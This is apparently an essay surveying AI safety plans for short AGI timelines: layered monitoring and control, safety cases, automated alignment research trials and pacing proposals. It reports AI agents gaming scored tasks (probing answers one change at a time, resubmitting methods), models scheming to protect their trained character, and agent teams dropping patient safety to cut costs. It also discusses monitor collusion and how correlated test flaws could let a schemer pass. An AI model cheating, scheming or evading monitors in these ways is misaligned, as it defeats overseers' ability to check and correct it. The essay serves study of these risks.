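He also wants researchers to understand scheming much better before AI takes over their work. They don't know enough about when it appears, or which kinds of training remove it and which only make it harder to see. Much of this research uses models deliberately trained to behave badly, so that researchers can study one part of the problem in isolation. Companies should also decide beforehand what they would do with a model they caught scheming, such as retraining it or discarding it. A company that first considers this in the middle of a race may choose whichever option is easier.

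Evaluations are in the first layer because without them nobody can tell whether the other measures work. Hobbhahn guesses that testing a safeguard properly takes at least as much work as inventing it. He also wants researchers to get better at predicting models' abilities before they appear, and to test what models tend to do as well as what they can do. Some results should be demonstrations that a politician can follow.

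The last part of this layer is security. Hobbhahn would also give a company's security staff each new model about three months before its release, so that they could use it to find and fix weaknesses in the company's systems.

### The second layer

Hobbhahn thinks the measures in the second layer would still reduce the risk substantially, but that they matter less than those in the first or are less likely to be ready. One of them is improving the alignment training that developers already use, which he thinks has worked better than he expected in 2020. In some experiments it worked almost too well, because models schemed to protect the helpful and harmless character their developers had given them. He would therefore put more effort into training models to accept correction and not to pursue long-term aims of their own. Placing this work in the second layer makes sense if no available training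 method can give enough confidence by itself. The measures in the first layer are meant for the case in which training has failed without anyone noticing.

Basic research, including most interpretability, is in the second layer because a company with two or three years left can't count on it. Hobbhahn would like some researchers to continue it and others to try the best current methods on realistic problems, for example by building a monitor from interpretability tools. He also wondered whether people should stop doing most experiments themselves and instead write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later, but he had not thought this through.

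Hobbhahn's next proposal is that companies explain their safety plans first to their own decision-makers, then to outside experts, and finally to the public in much more detail than they do now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and with leading the industry on transparency. Published plans can change, however, and the index also urged Anthropic to restore its weakened commitment to pause.

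The last item is a culture in which everyone at the company puts safety first. Hobbhahn thinks militaries may be the only organizations with anything like it today, and AI companies probably can't build one in time. He would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and who actively look for it. Otherwise the company should assume it can't trust most employees' judgment, and restrict them accordingly.

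### Would leaving something out be fatal?

Hobbhahn originally wrote that a plan missing any part of the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. One commenter, who liked the plan, thought this far too pessimistic. Suppose a company's AI reasoned legibly and faithfully, and the company monitored that reasoning well but had no second line of defence. The commenter thought the first AI to speed up alignment research would then very likely fail to scheme successfully, which is all the second condition requires. Hobbhahn conceded that his wording was too strong. He meant that leaving out any part would create more risk than humanity should accept, even if catastrophe remained far from certain.

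The correction makes the plan more useful, because a company that adopts only half of it still reduces the danger. It also means the boundary between the layers is less sharp than it looks.

Another commenter thought the plan neglected alignment itself. Control "only works until it fails", and monitoring helps only if the company stops using a model it has caught scheming, which a company in a race might not do. An AI that can do original research can also think about what its own goals imply, and may reach conclusions that its developers never tested. This objection is stronger for later systems than for the first.

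### Google DeepMind's anytime approach

Shah and colleagues also want measures that suit current models, but they don't plan around a particular year. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 but are very unsure when it will. They propose forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability and having the safeguards ready by then.

They also reverse Hobbhahn's priorities. Their first line of defence is to train a model that has the right aims, and monitoring is part of the second. They propose using AI to help people train a model whose work is too difficult for them to judge alone. Two copies of the model might each look for flaws in the other's answers and explain them to a person. If one copy hides a subtle mistake, the other gains by exposing it. The person's verdict then serves as feedback for training.

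Before relying on a model, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for misalignment:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Their view in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | Suitable for current models, but perhaps not for much longer |
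| Supervision | Overseers would notice harmful behaviour and correct it | Must hold even if AI monitors collude with the model |
| Incentives | Training gave the model the intended goal | Hard to show for situations that training didn't cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the model's workings proves it safe | Far off |

If AGI came soon, the first of the four arguments would fail and the fourth would not be ready, so a developer would have to combine the second and third. These correspond roughly to Hobbhahn's first layer and to the alignment training in his second layer. The two plans therefore differ less in practice than their rankings suggest.

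A measure that a company can apply at short notice may still take years to prepare, as the SL5 standard shows. Shah and colleagues leave out of their plan slower research, such as formal proofs and the theory of goal-directed systems, though they consider it worth funding. They also leave out governance, which they call "equally if not more important". If only one developer takes precautions against misuse, a criminal can use another company's model.

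### Jurkovic's advice for individuals

Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* offers a list of "robustly good actions" for people deciding what to do with their next three years. It draws on workshops with about 50 participants. Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027, and by AGI he meant AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

Most of the list follows from the rule that work matters only if it must be finished before AGI arrives, because AGI can do the rest. Jurkovic advises people to try to join the few organisations with real influence and to skip any step whose only purpose is to prepare for a later one. He suggests that researchers outside the AI companies multiply a project's importance by the chance that insiders will use it. His rough test is whether a company's employees would share the result on their internal chat. He also recommends making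 a plan for each year, becoming someone officials would call for advice, investing with AGI in mind and staying healthy enough to think clearly when events speed up.

Like Hobbhahn, he thought companies needed security that could withstand attacks by states and a safe way to hand research over to AI. He also wanted them to commit computing power to safety in advance, since it could matter a great deal whether safety gets 0.1% or 25% of the total. He paid more attention to governments than Hobbhahn did. He expected the US to take tight control of the AI companies in late 2026, and wanted experts to have plans ready so that officials wouldn't have to improvise. He put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%, mostly because of the tensions that AGI would create.

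In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median AGI forecast to the end of 2029 but still endorsed the list. A two-year shift is a fairly mild test of the list's robustness. Some items, such as looking after one's health, would be sensible on any timeline. But skipping preparation would look much worse if AGI took 20 years, and he accepts that his list gives less weight to slow projects than a 20-year timeline would justify.

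### How the forecast and assumptions have held up

Hobbhahn gave these as his median expectations:

| Year | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Half-hour machine-learning engineering tasks, or two to four hours with special effort |
| 2025 | Tasks of two to four hours, and sometimes modest research |
| 2026 | Eight-hour tasks reliably, and sometimes research good enough for a top conference |
| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company |
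| 2028 | Supply a company with 10,000 to a million automated researchers |
| 2029 | More than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, including physical ones |
| 2030 | Billions of superhuman systems work in every part of society |

So far the forecast has held up well. By December 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or longer, and some of their original research is excellent, though "reliably" still somewhat overstates their consistency. Jurkovic made similar predictions for 2025 and judged them fairly accurate, but slightly too high on some tests. The effects on the wider world were also smaller than he had expected. Progress has sped up since then, as Amodei notes.

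The crucial step, from 2026 to 2027, is still uncertain. A model that can finish many day-long tasks may still be unable to choose a good research problem or notice that a result is wrong. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, a year after Hobbhahn's date. That extra year would help with security, but the task force's goal of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 could still come too late.

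Hobbhahn's assumption that there would be no research breakthrough also looks sound, since the most ambitious safety programmes had not paid off by April 2026. The leading systems are still language models that write down much of their reasoning. Even the three-month delay looks realistic. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is about half that long, and its aims of better security and alignment are close to Hobbhahn's two conditions. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

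Hobbhahn's assumptions about governments have held up less well. He was right that there would be no major treaty, but the US government has become more active than his plan allowed for. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order under which companies can voluntarily let the government see a new model before anyone else.

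### The missing governments

A commenter named Akash had raised this objection as soon as the plan appeared. He accepted that governments might not react in time, but Hobbhahn had built that possibility into the plan, and so had left out everything that might make them react sooner or better. Akash suggested writing a second plan for short timelines, on the opposite assumption that technical tools won't be enough and that government action is the main hope. It would include:

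- demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and well-rehearsed briefings for senior policymakers by people chosen for the job
- a decision about what the trailing companies should do if one company gets far ahead, such as merging with it or jointly pressing the government to act
- emergency preparation by governments
- ready-made proposals for a national or international AI project, and ways to verify that companies and countries obey new rules

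Akash told those who thought the US government would never get involved that it had changed course abruptly before. It passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 2001 attacks, and ChatGPT made Washington pay attention to AI in a way few people had predicted. Hobbhahn answered that he would love to see someone write the government plan in detail.

Events since then have supported Akash, but they also show why getting a government involved is not enough. The order to Anthropic was about who could use its models, and early access under the executive order is voluntary. In June Amodei was still asking for compulsory tests for dangers such as loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government that acts suddenly will probably use whatever powers and proposals are already available, so it matters who has prepared them.

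The objection is strongest on security, where the technical plan depends on the state. RAND thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that only the government has the necessary powers, for example to detect foreign agents among a company's staff. It also points out that a company pays for each extra layer of protection while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In Hobbhahn's own scenario, the US government and military guard the AGI project, but his plan includes no step to persuade them to do so.

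### The weaknesses Hobbhahn lists

Hobbhahn described his plan as rough, with almost no theory behind it, and said he mainly wanted to provoke a better one. He would like to see a version in which the developer states how much risk it will accept and how much it will spend on safety, then works out which measures fit that budget. The plan would also need far more detail, and he thought each part could be a 50-page report.

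He also admits that he has combined safeguards without checking whether they fail in the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad behaviour will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. The second monitor would then increase confidence without catching anything more. He wanted experiments to test, for instance, whether simple probes fail on the same cases as monitors that read text.

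Finally, he noticed that a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay twice as much to keep its model's reasoning readable. If so, his premise rules out the spending that the measure at the top of his first layer requires. This criticism applies less to monitoring and probes because they cost so little, but monitors that read the chain of thought are of little use once the reasoning is no longer readable.

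One commenter argued that even if the plan succeeds, a careful developer might have only about nine weeks to use its trustworthy AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. Hobbhahn had set out to cover only the period before the plan succeeds, and expected the AI itself to do much of the remaining alignment research.

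## The case that AI will finish the work

Slow research would be worth doing even with AGI a few years away if the AI that Hobbhahn's plan is meant to deliver could also continue projects people had only begun. Vladimir_Nesov made this argument in April 2025, against the common view that short timelines leave time only for work that produces results quickly.

### How unfinished research could help

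Once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody has to decide what they should work on. People can point them towards a line of research only if they understand it well enough to describe it. Otherwise they must hope that the AI comes up with the idea unprompted and correctly judges how promising it is. Partial progress therefore gives people more directions to choose from when AI takes over the research. Vladimir_Nesov thinks this can justify starting work that people alone would need decades to finish, and that even research done in the last months before takeoff would be worthwhile.

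The argument that AI will finish the work supports slow research even if AGI comes early, whereas people usually defend such research by saying that AGI might come late. The argument matters most for agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and decision theory (how such a system should choose between actions), which have little chance of practical use soon. It matters less for interpretability and control because they may help with today's models.

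One commenter compared the situation to research on ageing, much of which consists of recording very slow changes. Some people think human research on ageing is pointless because they expect AI to solve the problem, but no AI can go back and take measurements that nobody took. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent may be long records of how deployed models behave.

The argument also affects the order of work. A researcher who expects to be interrupted permanently should begin with the parts that are useful by themselves. Another commenter suggested that if AI will continue the project, it is better to do the hard part first and to work out how to tell whether the approach is succeeding.

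### Final crunch time

Eli Tyre's 2021 essay *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* considered the claim that most alignment work will get done in the last few years or months before AGI, when researchers can see what AGI looks like and experiment on nearly finished systems. Tyre reasoned that if this is true, people should use the earlier years to prepare for that period.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, calls such late work "endgame safety". In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) he agrees that it is important and unavoidable, but he thinks people often draw the wrong conclusions from it. Late researchers will know more about AGI, but they will also be in a terrible hurry, since somebody less careful may deploy it first. He sorts the work roughly like this:

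| Work | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking what a bug in any line of an AGI's code would do | It has to | The code doesn't exist yet |
| Clarifying basic concepts | No | It probably takes years, however many people join in |
| Reaching broad agreement on counterintuitive ideas | No | Evidence and teaching take time, and some sceptics never change their minds |
| Building complex tools | No | People must design, test and fix them |
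| Training researchers | No | A field that hires very fast gets less competent people |
| Influencing which kind of AGI gets built | No | Other designs can't catch up once one is nearly finished |

If AI research were automated, copies of a capable AI would largely solve the problem of hiring researchers, and they could write tools quickly. They might also speed up conceptual work, though that is much less certain. People would still need time to agree on ideas, and a company or government that hasn't accepted an idea by the final stage before AGI may not act on it.

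Byrnes also warns that researchers may see a problem without being able to fix it. A team with an early AGI that reliably deceives people might "fix" it in a way that only makes the deception harder to catch. Or the team might discover that the whole design is wrong and have no time to start again.

Some people go further and want AGI to come sooner, so that the most productive safety research can begin. Byrnes replies that this is like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them up, when they would do better to work during those years too. One commenter doubted that anyone seriously held such a crude view.

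Another commenter offered a better version. Suppose three companies have the strongest models and one of them works mainly on safety. If AI took over research now, about a third of it might be on safety. If that happened two years later, five more companies might have caught up, none of them much interested in safety, and the share would be an eighth. The commenter admitted that this argument relies on several generous assumptions, including that AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. A third also looks high compared with the shares of computing power that Jurkovic considered.

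### Is it better than nearer work?

Charbel-Raphaël, who estimated that the loss of usefulness would be about tenfold, accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. But time spent on it can't be spent on monitoring current models or on policy. He also suspects motivated reasoning, because theorists who accept the argument can carry on as before. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

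Suppose a team has three years before AGI arrives. It can finish a modest monitoring tool worth 20, or half-finish a theory that would be worth 100 when complete and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the chance that AI completes the theory well, the draft has an expected value of 100*q*, which is more than the tool's 20 when *q* is above 20%. But AI might also develop the theory without a draft. If the chance of that is 10%, building the tool has an expected value of 20 + 10 = 30, so the draft is the better choice only when *q* is above 30%.

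| Chance that AI completes the half-finished theory well | Worth of starting the theory | Worth of the tool, if AI could never find the theory alone | Worth of the tool, if AI has a 10% chance of finding it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The draft is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a good theory by more than 20 percentage points. A flawed draft could lower that chance if the AI relies on it too much. Charbel-Raphaël worries that bad ideas could become entrenched this way.

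A tenfold cut would reduce the theory's worth from 100 to 10. The theory would keep some value, as Vladimir_Nesov claims, but only half as much as the tool. If a complete theory were worth 1,000, the same cut would leave 100, much more than the tool is worth. So two people can agree on the tenfold cut and still disagree about what to work on, because one of them thinks a finished theory would matter far more. Someone who believes that monitoring will fail on superintelligence has a good reason to value a finished theory that highly.

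### Who will have the computing power?

Jurkovic's point that an AI workforce may ignore research its company's leaders don't respect started a long argument. One commenter thought the leaders would hardly matter, because no company is far ahead of the others and the newest models soon go on sale, so outside researchers can use them on any project they like. An opponent replied that the companies have most of the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they would keep more of that power for themselves, and outsiders' projects would fall behind. The opponent added that faster alignment research would help little if the development of dangerous AI sped up more.

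The first commenter answered that only one of the large companies needs to sell access, and doubted that alignment research would run short of computing power. Someone else thought every company might stop selling at about the same point, for example when models became very good at hacking. Getting the best model 90 days late would also matter more if progress accelerated, because the gap between models could become as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

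Events have given some support to both sides. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, but outside groups such as the research organisation Epoch AI can still test several of the strongest models. Automated research has also been cheap so far. In the Anthropic trial described below, nine agents worked for five days for about $18,000. But they experimented on very small models, and the same work on the largest ones would cost far more.

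### The circularity objection

The most fundamental objection is that the plan is circular. People want AI to solve alignment, but they need to trust the AI's work, and they don't yet know how to make a powerful AI trustworthy. One commenter wrote that the AI assistant would itself be misaligned. Another thought the argument for the plan assumed that AI good enough to help would have few aims of its own. Someone replied that current systems do have few aims of their own. That reply was more convincing in 2025 than it is now that agents work alone for days.

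A better reply, which underlies Hobbhahn's plan, is that the first AI to do the research need not be fully aligned, as long as it isn't successfully scheming. Drafts written by people help because they leave less to the AI's judgment. People can also keep some of the work for themselves. One commenter's examples were methods for hiding information from AI and questions whose answers are hard to explain or judge.

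This reply breaks the circle only if people can tell good research from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI ever schemes. An honest AI could produce convincing research with unnoticed errors, and people could then rely on that research when deploying a misaligned successor. This risk depends on the kind of research, and trials in 2026 have given very different results for different kinds.

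### Trials on problems with a score

AI agents have done best on alignment problems where a computer can score the result. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisor. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model must learn from it without ending up equally bad. The score is called the performance gap recovered:

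PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a model's performance on test questions. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% if taught with correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work.

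Agents that humans had each given a different, loosely described direction improved faster and finished higher than agents with no assigned direction, which soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse than the loose directions. This fits Vladimir_Nesov's argument quite well, since loose directions were enough to make the agents much more productive.

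The methods worked less well outside the original task, which was judging chat responses. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When they tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it improved performance by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

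Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger trial in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents could see their scores on several tests but not the questions. A method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at general tasks. The best methods also worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

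For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. They proposed ideas for seven problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the methods the agents find.

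This time, 30 runs that began from a person's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. That seems to count against Vladimir_Nesov's argument, but both sets of agents had first read a survey of existing research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey on one problem, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that published human research helps even when a person's choice of direction doesn't. All ten problems already had a substantial literature and good tests, whereas agent foundations has a much smaller literature and almost no good tests.

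Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating data to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples. This is an impressive result for a model improving a stronger one, though the audit covers only failures that people already know to look for.

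Cheating was rarer than in April. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, but Chen and colleagues warn that later agents might.

### Open-ended research

Agents have done much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

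According to R&D World, the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers complained of weak experiments and conclusions the results didn't support. One reviewer, David Africa, called the choices of method "bizarre". Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were judging an AI's attempt at their own question. But a second model in a different setup failed in the same way.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This problem had a score, so a score alone doesn't guarantee success. The agents may also need a clear path to follow, as they had in the August trial.

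Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

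That last habit is particularly worrying for automated alignment research, where AI would review much of what AI produces. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about six weeks. A failure in November 2026 is weak evidence about what models will do in 2028.

AI has done much better in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch's mathematics index. AI systems now also prove results that people had failed to prove. Some of these proofs are in a formal language that a simple program can check line by line, so a reader has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem but doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. Epoch's staff had to grade every submission by hand. AI's record in mathematics also makes it hard to blame its failures elsewhere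 on a general inability to have new ideas.

If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the rest will limit the whole. Kirgis and colleagues make this point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of a project's work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. Hobbhahn imagines a century of safety research done in under a year. That would require AI to do more than 99% of the work, even if its share took no time.

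*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and agents creating AI benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Its tests also showed that current agents aren't good enough at finding where an AI has cheated, so it would be risky to leave that checking to them for now.

### What changes when agents work in teams

Automated research would probably use large teams of agents, and a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

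No program could both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even a perfect program would have cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and teams were much more willing than single agents to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only about one for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a good result on one task doesn't mean a team is safe on the next.

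Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. A manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice harm, they often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. People usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here that meant nobody took responsibility for the patients' safety.

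Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best approach was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. A company could do this quite easily.

These were software and consulting tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal, so they don't directly show what a research team would do. But the same failure is easy to imagine in research. An agent running one of 50 experiments might notice that the overall conclusion doesn't follow and say nothing. Giving one agent responsibility for the conclusion would help only if that agent could judge it correctly.

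### Why it matters so much whether people can check the results

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong. The pessimists' worry about training on people's approval applies to these tasks, and more review by the same kind of people won't help.

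Alignment research has many such tasks because nobody can directly measure what matters most. A company can't give a dangerous AI real power just to see whether it misbehaves, so it has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal. Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can train a model, test it and try again. AI may therefore speed up their work more than alignment research, as the pessimists suspect. Chen and colleagues expect something similar, because the more serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each test of a remedy will be slow.

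Science normally corrects its mistakes by trial and error, but an AI wrongly judged safe could be deployed before anyone finds the error. AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Researchers run ten tests, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%, and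 a thousand more tests with the same flaw would hardly change it. Copies of one AI share training and blind spots, so their studies are especially likely to share a flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, but neither is ready. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. Or they could break a hard judgment into easier ones, as in Shah and colleagues' proposal to have two copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Some of these smaller judgments would still be hard, though, and no current method reliably combines uncertain answers that depend on the same assumptions.

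Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think people's main task is now to design good tests, and that agents can then do much of the searching. If agents found a general solution to weak supervision, AI could help with problems that have no score. Anthropic accepts that measuring success in alignment research is "enormously challenging", so designing those tests may be the slowest part. Test design is also a better candidate for early human work than most theory, because a good test is useful whether or not AI takes over the research.

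### A trial that could settle the matter

None of the trials so far has tested Vladimir_Nesov's claim directly, but Bowkis and colleagues propose one that comes close. Researchers would take the records of a finished project, including its notes, drafts and code, and cut them off partway. AI agents would continue from there, and researchers could compare their results with what people achieved. The project would have to be more recent than the agents' training data so that the agents couldn't already know the answer.

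A test of the value of unfinished work should give half the agents the records and the other half only the research question. The original researchers could grade the results, as in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, but without knowing which agents had the records. The test would need dozens of projects, many of them theoretical, since the argument is mainly about theory. The organisers could also plant a mistake in some of the records. Charbel-Raphaël's worry about bad ideas would look less serious if the agents found the mistake, but if they built on it, leaving them a flawed draft might be worse than leaving them nothing.

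If the agents with records did clearly better, that would be strong evidence that human drafts keep their value. If both groups did well, AI wouldn't need the drafts. If both did badly, AI would have to improve before it could use the drafts, and the trial would be worth repeating with each new generation of models.

The graders might miss the same errors as everyone else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this with problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Non-experts would supervise the agents, and experts would then count the mistakes that got through. That would give some idea of how research might go when even experts can't reliably judge the work. The test wouldn't rule out an AI that behaves well in trials and sabotages the research later, so a company would still need separate evidence that its AI isn't scheming.

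## The case for buying time

A trial like that would take months to run, and AI companies may not wait for the result. The plans described so far are mostly limited to what safety researchers can do within the companies' schedule. People who put buying time first want to change that schedule. Extra time would help almost every other plan. Slow research would get more of the serial time it needs, companies would have longer to secure their models, and people could check more of an AI's work before relying on it.

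Support for this view grew quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI without stopping it. The letter left open how much to use those tools. Amodei's first pacing essay followed in September. In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further and called for a pause until alignment and security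 are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

People who want to buy time don't all want the same thing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. As a result, Leicht argues, opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive.

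### Five ways to slow AI down

The simplest way to buy time is to delay a training run. A company can do this alone and immediately, and outsiders can easily understand it. But the company's researchers keep working in the meantime.

A waiting period targets the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. A company that finishes a new model can't use it for capabilities research until a fixed time has passed. It can still sell the model and, under most versions of the idea, use it for safety research straight away. A stricter variant is a freeze, under which no model above a chosen level of ability may help with AI research at all.

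Governments or the companies themselves could also cap the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a cap cuts capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. To show that it was obeying the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Safety work that also makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, though Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary crisply. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company says are not capabilities work. They think auditors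 could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

Such records would be useful for much more than caps. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a waiting period also needs them, because a company could otherwise break the rule using chips that nobody was monitoring.

Another option is to block a stronger model until its developer has shown that it is safe. Of the measures a single country could take, only this one makes the length of the delay depend on the progress of safety research. Anthropic's promise to pause was a voluntary version of this, but the company has since weakened it. Deciding what counts as safe is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more measurable limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree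 not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but worse than other options, because companies could game it. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki notes that the limit would also miss improvements made after the main stage of training.

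The last option is an international halt, in which countries agree to stop developing stronger AI and check that the others have done so. This could buy more time than the other options but also requires more cooperation.

### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

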